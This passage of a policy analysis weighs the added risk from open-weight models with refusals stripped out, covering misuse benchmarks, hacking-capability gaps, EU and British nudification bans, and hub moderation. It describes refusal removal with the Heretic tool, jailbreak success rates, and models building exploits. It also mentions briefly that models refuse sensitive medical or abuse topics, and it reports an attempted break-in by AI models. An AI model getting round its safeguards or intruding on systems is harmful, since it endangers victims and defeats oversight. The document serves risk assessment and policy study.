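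Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six may still have been right about the danger, but they did not show that open models had increased it.

The researchers also assessed two harms themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model this way. They judged the marginal risk from fake nudes to be considerable, because people with no Photoshop skills could now make sexual images of a particular person, and nobody could withdraw the programs, which ran on ordinary laptops and phones.

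The judgement about software flaws depended on defenders keeping better tools than attackers, and it dates from February 2024, when models were much weaker. The framework's designers also acknowledge that it does not compare the added risk with the benefits of openness and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

Estimates of added risk depend heavily on what open models are compared with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a policy brief by some of the same researchers that suggests comparing them with closed models and with technology that already existed. But the second baseline keeps changing. Hugging Face already has more than ten thousand unrestricted repositories, so one more adds almost nothing, and the same was true of the one uploaded the day before. Someone who assesses releases one at a time could therefore find each one harmless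 even if together they had done a lot of damage.

### Three steps, three comparisons

Each part of open distribution builds on the one before, so each needs its own comparison.

| Step | Compare it with a world where | Who gains most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing weights | people have only closed models and web search | skilled groups, and businesses that build services on the model |
| Hosting ready-made unrestricted copies | the weights are public, but users must remove the refusals themselves | people who can run a model but not alter one |
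| One-click installation | the copies exist, but running one takes a terminal | beginners |

This also affects what counts as a substitute. A nudify website, for example, is a substitute for running a model locally, so it makes an easy installer less important. But if the website runs on an open-weight model, it would not exist in the same form without published weights, so it is also part of the harm that publishing them made possible.

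People who think open distribution adds little risk usually argue that the information is already online, that people misuse closed models too, and that determined people can remove refusals without help. They add that open models are behind the best closed ones and help defenders as much as attackers. All five claims are partly true, but they apply to different steps, and one undermines the case for publishing weights.

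### Is the information already online?

Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, told Huo that an AI model is an information processing and retrieval system like a search engine. If that is right, an unrestricted model mostly saves its user time. The best reply is that, unlike a page of search results, a model also selects and combines information, adapts it to one person's situation and answers follow-up questions.

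Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks terrorists' use of technology, tried to measure the difference in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026). The group graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to prompts covering 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on its list. For comparison, it had software run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded how much the model's answer added to those results.

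Tech Against Terrorism judged that about a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information. Nine of them gave instructions that the group considered accurate enough to act on.

"At least one" is an easy standard to meet. Each model answered about 92 prompts, so if just one answer in a hundred beat the web search, about 16 of the 27 models would do so at least once. Only some of the prompts concerned these weapons, so the real rate must have been higher than one in a hundred, but the number of models is weak evidence of how often it happened.

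The figure of one third is more informative, but it is surprisingly high. The models fully refused 57% of the prompts, so if a third of all answers beat the web search, about three-quarters of the remaining 43% did, even though some of the models tested had as few as 7 billion weights. Models may really be that much better than a search engine at this kind of task. The automated search may also have been weaker than a patient person's, or the graders may have been generous.

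Every prompt got a single answer, with no follow-up or retry after a refusal, so Hadley calls the figures a lower bound. That is reasonable for how often the models comply, since a real user could ask again. But the group graded only the text and did not test what anyone could do with it, so the results could still overstate the practical danger. Hadley also has a stake in the findings, as founder of Tech Against Terrorism and director of the benchmark, and recommends that specialists in particular threats build more tests like it. However, Hadley also calls open models among the most valuable developments in the field.

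Controlled trials are better evidence of practical danger, because they compare what people achieve with a model and without one. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues. Neither found that language models significantly increased access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Those results may not hold for models two years newer. Kapoor and colleagues also make a point that has held up better: information may not be the main obstacle, because someone with perfect instructions still needs materials, equipment and practice.

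The claim that everything is already online is weaker than it was in 2024, although nobody in the pilot had to build anything. The claim fails completely for fake nudes, because a model can make a sexual picture of a classmate when there is none online to find.

### Misuse of closed models

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot somewhat supports the view that closed models are no safer than open ones. Hadley writes that safety did not depend on whether a model was closed or open. The two safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. The safeguards on many of the others were easy to get around. The models answered 17% of requests when the prompt stated an intention to do harm, and 42% when it gave research as the reason.

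The pilot also included two unrestricted models from public repositories, which answered 89% and 100% of the requests. Someone who openly states a harmful purpose therefore gains a great deal from an unrestricted model, but someone willing to lie gains less. The ordinary models already answered an average of 42% of requests that gave a false purpose, and a liar can try several and keep the best answer.

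But even when a closed model answers as an open one would, its operator can notice the misuse afterwards and ban the user.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared Claude's safeguards with those of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose altered versions caused trouble for Hugging Face. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude in competition with GLM-5.3 and has had years to train Claude against well-known tricks. A skilled attacker might find other techniques that work on Claude.

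Kapoor and colleagues point out that a company monitoring its model can't easily tell whether a customer who looks for software flaws means any harm. A request to undress someone in a photograph is easier to recognise, so closed models offer more protection against fake nudes than against hacking.

### Removing refusals without help

According to Huo, Heretic can remove the refusals from a small model in as little as a few minutes. Doing this to the largest models costs more, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the price for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. A criminal group could easily pay that, though it is a lot of money for a curious teenager. Deleting every unrestricted copy from a hub would therefore not stop anyone with modest skill and money from making their own.

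If anyone can remove a model's refusals in an afternoon, that is a good argument that hosting ready-made unrestricted copies adds little for determined people. But it makes publishing the weights look worse, because a laboratory that publishes a model has then in effect published an unrestricted one. Someone who defends hubs this way cannot also defend the original release by pointing to the model's safety training.

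Attackers may not need an altered copy of a model for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers simply asked again. An unrestricted version of such a model adds little for hacking. It adds more for requests that ordinary open models usually refuse. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, the models refused about 80% of prompts about explosives but answered roughly two-thirds of those about planning and avoiding detection, so removing the refusals makes a much bigger difference to the explosives prompts.

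Ready-made copies and easy installers matter most for people who might do harm on impulse, or who have only a vague interest and give up at the first obstacle. Civitai's ban on models of real people must have stopped some of them, though nobody knows how many. Nobody has measured the effect of easy installers on use either, because the best data are about programmers.

### How far behind are the models people can run?

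Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones for years, but the size of the gap depends on which models and skills one compares.

| Models | Skill | Lag behind the best closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best open-weight models of any size, January to May 2026 | general ability | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
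| Models that fit on one top gaming card, up to August 2025 | general ability | 6 to 12 months |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index. The gap has not closed on that measure, since *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months. The second comes from AISI, which found that the gap in hacking had narrowed after being 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The third comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

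Only the last row describes models that people run at home. Epoch AI based it on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a card that then cost up to $2,500, and on models with up to about 33 billion weights. Most people's computers have much less memory than that card, but some far smaller models also do well in Epoch AI's data. In May 2025 an 8-billion-weight model from DeepSeek scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's closed o1-mini had reached about the same score eight months earlier, so on this test, at least, the lag for an ordinary laptop was shorter than the difference in size would suggest.

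A single test can be misleading, however. Tencent's Hunyuan, with only 4 billion weights, also scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, 11 months after o1-mini. But on MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, it scored 52%, barely more than the 50% that Claude 2.1 scored in November 2023, 21 months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. These figures are more than a year old, and both small models and the best closed ones have improved since.

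The hacking tests are more recent, but the models in them are very large. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI was about to publish (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

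The other test gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best American models built full exploits for an average of 20 flaws, which would let an attacker run any code on the victim's machine, while Kimi K3 built none.

Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route through it built in on purpose. The test also started with the attacker already inside the network. But the comparison makes closed models look more useful to criminals than they are, because the testers measured the American models' full ability by switching off safeguards that are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so criminals could find it more useful even though it is weaker.

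GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap two months later. In Anthropic's tests, which used flaws in the same part of Chrome, it succeeded in 12% of attempts, close to the rate for Claude Mythos Preview. Vonk reports 50 full exploits for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, each in 410 attempts. In April 2026, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for a general release and had shared it only with selected defenders. On a second test, which required a model to take control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded in none.

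Anthropic benefits commercially if people think an open competitor is dangerous, but others have reached similar conclusions. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In tests by the security research firm Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

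GLM-5.3 still trails newer closed models. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the exploit benchmark and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. That gap does little to protect an unpatched computer, because whether an attack works depends on the attacker's model and the victim's defences. A lag of five months only delays the danger until the open model can do whatever worried people about the closed one.

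None of this has reached home computers yet. GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion weights, so it needs some 350 GB even at four bits each. Hadley mentions a model with 2.8 trillion, which would need 1.4 terabytes. A criminal group can rent servers for a model that size, or someone can offer a version without refusals as a paid service from a country that tolerates it. That risk comes from publishing the weights, and desktop runners and one-click installers contribute almost nothing to it.

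It is hard to predict how long this will last. If the lag of 6 to 12 months estimated by Epoch AI still held and applied to hacking, a gaming computer could run the equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. Both conditions are doubtful. The estimate is based on exam questions and chat quality, but a long attack requires a model to keep track of a plan over many steps, and small models may be considerably worse at that.

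### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Open-weight models have helped defenders in computer security. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 is the first open-weight model the company Graphistry has judged close enough to the best closed ones to recommend for security work. Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attempted break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026, according to The Decoder.

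A security consultant told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking.

Attackers and defenders with equal access to a model don't necessarily benefit equally. A defender who finds a flaw has to write a fix, test it and get millions of people to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw and one machine without the fix. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged this imbalance in 2024, but expected defenders to have better access to the systems they protect and to the best tools than attackers would.

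Defenders therefore benefit most when they get a model first. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's chosen partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. AISI likewise describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Once a laboratory publishes a model's weights, defenders lose that head start for every model of similar ability.

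A developer can preserve some of the head start by delaying publication. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, giving selected partners access before it released the weights. A Beijing researcher told Baptista and Chen that this appeared to be the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Those systems can protect the version on the company's own servers, but anyone who runs the weights elsewhere can leave them out.

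Outside computer security, defenders seem to gain little from unrestricted models. Police may be able to use one to simulate a plot, but they can't remove the weaknesses of a crowded street the way a developer can patch software. A girl whose classmates make fake nudes of her is not protected by having the same program herself.

### An example with invented numbers

A multiplication shows why the answer differs so much between harms. The added harm is the number of users multiplied by the share who intend harm, the share of those who have no substitute, and the added chance that they succeed. Every number in the table below is invented.

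| Invented input | Abuse imagery | Attack with a weapon |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Users in a year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share with harmful intent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Share of those without a substitute | 30% | 20% |
| Added chance of success | 80% | 1% |
| Result | 240 more people making images | 0.02 more attacks |

For imagery, 1,000 of the million users want to make illegal pictures, 300 of them have no other way to do it, and 240 succeed. For weapons, ten people want to carry out an attack, two of them depend on the model, and the model raises each one's chance of success by one percentage point. That comes to an average of one extra attack every 50 years.

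Image generators and text models differ most in how much they raise the chance that a crime succeeds. With an image generator, making the picture is itself the crime, and the harm begins once the picture exists. A text model helps with only one part of an attack, and the attacker still has to obtain materials, build something that works and avoid arrest.

The two results are also uncertain for different reasons. In the imagery example, even if every attempt succeeded, the total would rise only from 240 to 300. The share of people with no substitute for the model matters more, and it is hard to estimate because some could use a website instead. In the weapons example, the added chance of success could easily be ten times higher or lower than 1%, so the model might cause anywhere from one extra attack every five years to one every 500. The pilot by Tech Against Terrorism doesn't narrow this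 range much, because better answers don't necessarily make an attack more likely to succeed.

The severity of an attack can reverse the comparison. If the extra attack killed ten people, it would add an average of 0.2 deaths a year. If it killed 100,000, it would add an average of 2,000, although the chance of success with such a weapon would presumably be far below 1%. People who worry mainly about pandemics and people who worry mainly about abuse images can therefore disagree about which of the same model's risks is larger without either group being wrong.

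The formula leaves out some things that could matter. It treats harmful intent as constant, although Hadley and Hunter of NCITE both argue that an encouraging model can strengthen it. It also doesn't subtract benefits, such as the repair of software flaws.

The same invented example can show how much each of the three steps adds. Suppose that, of the 300 people who depend on a local image model, 10% would succeed if only the original weights were public, 40% if ready-made unrestricted copies were also available, and 80% if there were easy installers as well. Publishing the weights would then account for 30 of the 240 people who succeed, hosting the copies for another 90, and providing the installers for the remaining 120.

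For weapons, the proportions would probably be very different, because someone able to build a working weapon can probably also learn to use a terminal. If the added chance of success were 0.8% with the weights alone, 0.9% with ready-made copies and 1% with installers, publishing the weights would account for four-fifths of the added risk. Nobody can recall weights that are already public, so for existing models only the risk added by ready-made copies and installers can still change. In this example, that is most of the added risk from imagery but only a fifth of the added risk from weapons.

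## What can hosts, app makers and lawmakers do, and would it work?

No law in the European Union, Britain or the United States clearly forbids publishing a text model that someone has modified so that it no longer refuses requests. Lawmakers have concentrated on sexual images, and their broadest rule so far is an EU ban on "nudification" systems, which has applied since 2 December 2026. Hosts and app makers could do more than the law requires, but a determined user could get around most of the measures available to them. The value of those measures therefore depends on how many other people they would deter.

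### The new EU ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. One covers AI systems that make realistic pictures, videos or recordings of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material, including entirely synthetic material. Neither is aimed at text, so they don't cover a chatbot that will write erotic stories or phishing emails.

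A supplier breaks the law if its system's purpose is to make such material. The supplier of a general image generator can also break it if the generator lacks adequate safeguards and banned material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output.

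For image generators at home, the developer's responsibility depends largely on what counts as a "significant modification", which the article containing the ban does not define. The developer is probably not responsible if a user has to retrain the generator before it will produce nudes, but may be if the user only has to download an add-on and pick it from a menu.

It is also unclear whether a downloadable model counts as an "AI system", because its weights do nothing until someone loads them into a program. The AI Act exempts most free and open-source systems, but not from these bans, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (2026), Alexandersson thinks the ban can cover someone who modifies a general model and supplies a finished system for making the banned material, but that it is less obvious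 whether the ban covers distributing the weights alone. In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026), Köver writes more confidently that anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model is liable for the result as if it were a new system.

The two accounts agree about a complete program for undressing people but leave open the most common case, a bare file on Hugging Face. The European Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines on the bans until 8 January 2027, and the final version may settle the question. Until then, a bundled installer or a Hugging Face Space is easier to target than a GGUF file, because it already combines the model with a program that runs it.

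| Who | What EU law requires | Does it reach a downloadable model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | adequate safeguards on an image generator that could foreseeably make banned material | yes, but probably not for what others retrain it to do |
| Person who modifies a model | responsibility for the modified system | yes for a complete nudification program, unclear for bare weights |
| Host | prompt action once it knows that content is illegal | yes, if the model itself is illegal |
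| App maker | the same safeguards as a developer, if the app makes images | rarely for chat programs |
| User | no use of AI to make banned material | yes, but private use may be exempt |

### Modifiers, hosts and users

The AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained them. The Commission's guidelines explain when someone who modifies a model takes over these duties, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The July 2025 version sets the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so hardly any producer of unrestricted models would have these duties.

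The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, governs hosts. A host is not liable for an illegal upload until it learns that the upload is illegal, and must then remove it promptly. It must accept reports from the public but does not have to search for illegal content. The nudification ban could make reports about models more effective, because anyone who reports a model built to undress people can now cite a law against it.

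*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Digital Services Act for setting no fixed deadline for removals and reserving its strongest duties for the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face had 18 million users worldwide in September, so it is probably exempt from those duties, although that figure may leave out visitors without an account.

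Users may also escape the new ban. Alexandersson writes that it applies to private individuals, but the AI Act imposes no obligations on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home may be outside the Act, depending on how courts read the exemption. National criminal law can still apply and probably matters more for home users.

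The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a firm with €1 million in annual sales could pay at most €70,000.

Enforcement has started with large companies. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, but none to a model hub. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* (2026) had argued in July that such a ban would miss the models behind the apps, because anyone could build another app on the same model.

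On the afternoon the EU ban began, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The one that seemed to be down was governed by Estonian law. One day is too short to judge a law. But these sites have customers and take payments, which the authorities can trace, while many accounts on a model hub have no customers or payments.

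### Britain and the United States

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contains an offence that fits downloadable models more closely than the EU ban does. It applies to anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies an image generator designed or adapted for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Because possession is enough, prosecutors would not need to prove that the generator on a seized laptop had made any particular picture. An ordinary image generator would not count unless someone had adapted it for this purpose.

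The British government has also been preparing a law against nudification tools. The Next Web reported in July that the government planned to have it in place by the end of the year. According to Digital Watch, ministers want platforms to remove an intimate image everywhere once someone flags it and to block later uploads by matching digital fingerprints. They also plan to have internet providers block sites that refuse to comply.

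In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Shultz and colleagues report that Britain now has a 48-hour rule too. These rules cover pictures, so a woman who finds a model of her face on a hub may be able to get the sample pictures removed while the model stays available.

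State laws on AI safety mostly apply to the biggest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it doesn't cover hobbyists who remove refusals from models.

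Some members of Congress are more worried about where open models come from. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

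These proposals would barely affect unrestricted models on home computers. They would restrict contractors and infrastructure operators, and they depend on who trained a model, not on whether it refuses requests. Even if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing weights, producers could go back to Llama, Gemma and Mistral, and new American open models would give them more options.

### Deleting the copies

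Hugging Face could delete many more unrestricted models without waiting for a new law. Counts from 10a Labs give a rough estimate of what would be left. The three largest redistributors made 4,205 of the 8,164 compressed copies (2,905, 936 and 364). Deleting all of theirs would leave 3,959, reducing the number of copies per original from 2.35 to 1.14, based on 3,471 originals. Also deleting the 218 and 127 copies made by the next two accounts would leave 3,614, still slightly more than one per original.

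The originals themselves would also remain, ready for someone else to convert.

But the average is much higher for popular models than for obscure ones. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals by huihui-ai, a leading producer. If those copies disappeared at the same rate as the rest, about 870 would survive, or more than four per original. The other 3,279 originals would have about 3,090 copies between them, slightly fewer than one each. Many obscure models would then have no version ready for a home computer. Few users would miss them, since popular models do much the same thing.

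Downloads could fall more than the number of copies, at least at first. Mradermacher alone served more than a fifth of the downloads Sokhansanj counted, so many people would find their usual source gone. We don't know how many of them would give up rather than click on the next result. Triangle104's disappearance from Hugging Face was a natural test, but nobody has published download figures from before and after.

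Deletion might do more to slow the supply of new models. Without mradermacher, new originals would reach home computers more slowly until another account took over, as happened after TheBloke. The delay might be short because the conversion software is free.

Closing whole accounts would also hurt people who want ordinary models. The student developer among the top three has published more than 26,000 models, and 10a Labs classed only 364 of them as copies of unrestricted ones. Closing that account would remove about 70 other models for every unrestricted one. Hugging Face could delete individual files instead, but its staff would then have to decide which of the 26,000 to remove.

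### Where the models would go

Some of the deleted models would reappear on other sites, such as ModelScope, and others are already in Ollama's registry. Huo reports that Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available if hubs take down models made with it. People could then use Heretic to make replacements.

The best measurement of how many deleted models move to other hosts comes from Civitai's ban on models of real people. Only about a tenth of the models it deleted reappeared on Hugging Face. If unrestricted text models followed the same pattern, the tenth that reappeared would presumably include most of the ones people want.

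A ban by Hugging Face would be harder to get around in some ways than Civitai's, because Civitai's archivists could move to Hugging Face. Text models also take up much more space than small image add-ons. The models in the LibreAGI archive average about 28 GB each. At that size, the roughly 12,000 repositories that 10a Labs found would fill about 340 terabytes, which is too much for most hobbyists but not for a company or a large group sharing files over BitTorrent. But an archive of the hundred most popular models would fit on a single hard drive.

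People can get around a ban by one kind of gatekeeper, as nudification apps show. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps specifically aimed at making nudes in Apple's and Google's stores, but a Google search immediately led to pages that listed and promoted nudification websites. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported, however, that such tools often have apps in both stores. Both may be right, since an app can pass as an ordinary photo editor.

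Ten leading nudification websites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator. Indicator attributes the steady traffic partly to technology companies that keep serving the sites. Meta, for example, had run at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 such tools since 10 September.

Shultz and colleagues want to hold the whole chain responsible, including app stores, payment providers, hosts and the companies that register web addresses. They also want search engines to remove all results for a site once the authorities seize it. When they searched for the 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material, they found search records for 26 members from sites that were no longer online.

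Pressure from payment processors, app stores and search engines would work better against websites than against free model files. Civitai needed payment processors, so they could force it to change its rules. People who share a model over BitTorrent don't need any of these services.

### Logins and age checks

Hubs could keep unrestricted models but require users to log in, accept conditions or prove their age before downloading them. Hugging Face already lets owners restrict access to their models, so it could make this compulsory for some categories. The easiest route for beginners is to download a model from a runner's search results. With a login requirement, they would first have to create an account and connect it to the runner.

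No study has measured how many people decide against downloading an open-weight model when a hub sets conditions for downloading it. The hub would also have to apply the same conditions to every compressed copy of the model.

An age check has the clearest purpose, because minors can now install an unrestricted model without giving any information about themselves. But it would stop only minors who know neither an adult willing to download the file nor another website that has it. It would also require adults to identify themselves to a company before using a tool that many chose for privacy. Someone with an embarrassing medical question has good reason not to want their name linked to a list of uncensored models. Checks that confirm age without recording identity would reduce this loss of privacy.

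### Automatic detection

In August 2026, a week after it published its audit of Hugging Face, AI Forensics announced a prototype that tests whether an app can make nonconsensual nudes. The group ran it on Hugging Face Spaces and automatically found apps that could. The group concluded that such detection is technically feasible and would substantially reduce the risks described in its audit. The announcement doesn't include an error rate for the prototype.

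The prototype suits Spaces because they are already running and can respond to a test request. A downloadable model is only a file, so Hugging Face would have to load it onto a suitable computer, send it requests and judge the answers, then repeat this for each new upload. This would take little computing power for one small model but a lot for millions of models, some of which need a whole server.

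Even an accurate test would produce many false alarms, because unrestricted models are rare. Suppose a test caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of all other models (both rates are invented). On a hub with 3 million models, of which 12,000 were unrestricted, the test would correctly flag 11,400 and wrongly flag about 30,000. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged models would be ordinary.

Hugging Face could avoid much of this by first searching names and descriptions for telltale words. 10a Labs found repositories mainly in this way, and 30% of them were false alarms, so people would still need to check the results. If Hugging Face deleted models with "uncensored" in their names, producers would probably stop using the word. This would make the models harder for moderators to find, but also for newcomers.

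A base model has no refusal training, so it might also fail a test of refusals even though nobody has altered it. Fingerprints avoid this problem because they identify exact copies of files that a moderator has already judged. But compressing a model changes its fingerprint, so the hub would need to record each version separately.

Detection is most promising for image add-ons made to depict a particular person naked or to produce child abuse images, because their purpose is narrow and a positive result is much more informative. A test of a general text model can show whether it refuses requests, but not why someone published it. 10a Labs similarly notes that an application's description usually reveals more about its use than a model's page does.

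### Catalogues and defaults

Runner makers could make unrestricted models less visible to newcomers. Ollama could remove Dolphin and other unrestricted families from its registry, and LM Studio could leave them out of its search results unless the user changes a setting. Legitimate users would lose little, since they could still download a file from a hub and open it.

The main evidence that this measure would matter is the large share of GitHub projects in 10a Labs' study that mention Ollama or use Dolphin. But a programmer could replace a registry model with one from Hugging Face by changing a line of text. Beginners might not know that another source exists, so the measure could affect them more than the people in the data.

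A milder option is to label the models. Before a download starts, a runner could show a notice that someone other than the original laboratory altered the model to remove its refusals. Some users would take the notice as a recommendation, but it would help people who chose such a model by accident. It might also make others consider whether they trust the account that uploaded the model, which is worth doing after the malware attacks of November.

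Defaults matter most in bundled installers and small applications that choose the model for the user. Their makers could make an ordinary model the default and keep the unrestricted one as an option. A law could require this of companies, but it would be hard to enforce against a hobbyist's project on GitHub. Much of the underlying software is also open source, so people who disliked a restriction could publish a version without it.

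### Changing the models before release

Only developers can act before the weights are public. Training a model to refuse more firmly does not help much when Heretic can undo that training in minutes. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, but the best evidence for it so far concerns biological weapons.

Biology is a favourable case, because most users never need the details of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Other harms depend on ordinary skills. Fraud takes little more than the ability to write a convincing letter, and a model that can find and repair software flaws has most of the skills required to exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted by Huo, warns that features with beneficial uses in medicine or research "can be repurposed for harm".

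Image developers have already tried leaving material out. In November 2022, Stability AI removed most nudity from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2. Users complained that the new version drew people badly. The filter had also discarded many harmless pictures, so the company loosened it in the next release. Home users can also train a missing subject back into an image model with an add-on, which takes far less work than restoring a whole field of biology to a text model.

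The EU ban gives image developers a stronger reason to keep trying, because it includes data cleaning among the possible safeguards. But better training affects only future models. This could still help against hacking, since attackers will want recent models and old ones become less useful as defences improve. However, people already have image generators good enough to make fake nudes.

### Does inconvenience deter people?

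People can get around all these measures, but they have to know how and make the effort. Free programs for making fake nudes at home have existed for years, yet many 4chan posters still ask strangers to make them, which suggests that the effort deters some people.

Making these models harder to get also helps most against people other defences tend to miss, such as a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate that afternoon. The teenager may lose the urge if the first search finds nothing.

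Someone who finds local models too much trouble can often use a nudification website or an ordinary chatbot instead. Making local image generators harder to install could therefore lead some people to use those websites, without reducing the harm to victims.

Such a shift would still help the authorities, because a hosted service has an operator they can fine. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* reports that Australia's online safety regulator took action against a British company behind three of the world's most widely used nudification services. The regulator could not have taken the same action against thousands of private computers. Restrictions on local image models therefore make more sense alongside firm enforcement against the websites than on their own.

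Inconvenience deters people with weak reasons for using a model, whether those reasons are good or bad. A novelist who wants a more violent villain may give up sooner than a fraudster who expects to earn money. Restrictions could then reduce the total number of users while raising the share who mean harm. They would be worthwhile only if the casual users who give up include enough people who would have hurt someone.

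### The case against restriction

Critics of restriction fear it would concentrate power. According to Köver's summary, the German organisation AlgorithmWatch warns against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by others. It argues that such liability would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. Köver thinks the new EU rules take account of this concern by making the person who modifies a model responsible for the modified version.

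Weidmann's broader fear is that only the powerful would have unrestricted models. This is a serious objection to stopping the publication of weights, because that would leave everyone dependent on a few companies, but it is a weaker objection to removing altered copies from a hub. An ordinary open model can already do most of what an unrestricted one can. Anyone who needs the rest can easily remove the refusals themselves, which makes a hub's ban less effective but also less oppressive.

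Restrictions could also hinder security work and research into how safeguards fail. The EU ban on systems that make child abuse material allows authorised testing and police work. A hub could give similar access to universities and security companies, but independent researchers and hobbyists, who find many flaws, would have more trouble proving who they are.

Privacy is a stronger reason to protect local models in general than to protect unrestricted ones. A therapist who wants to keep patients' records on one computer can use an ordinary local model for most of the work. But ordinary models may refuse to discuss sexual abuse, drugs or violence, which are also the subjects people least want to share with a company. Removing unrestricted models would force some people who need to discuss these subjects to choose between an unhelpful local model and a hosted one that keeps records.

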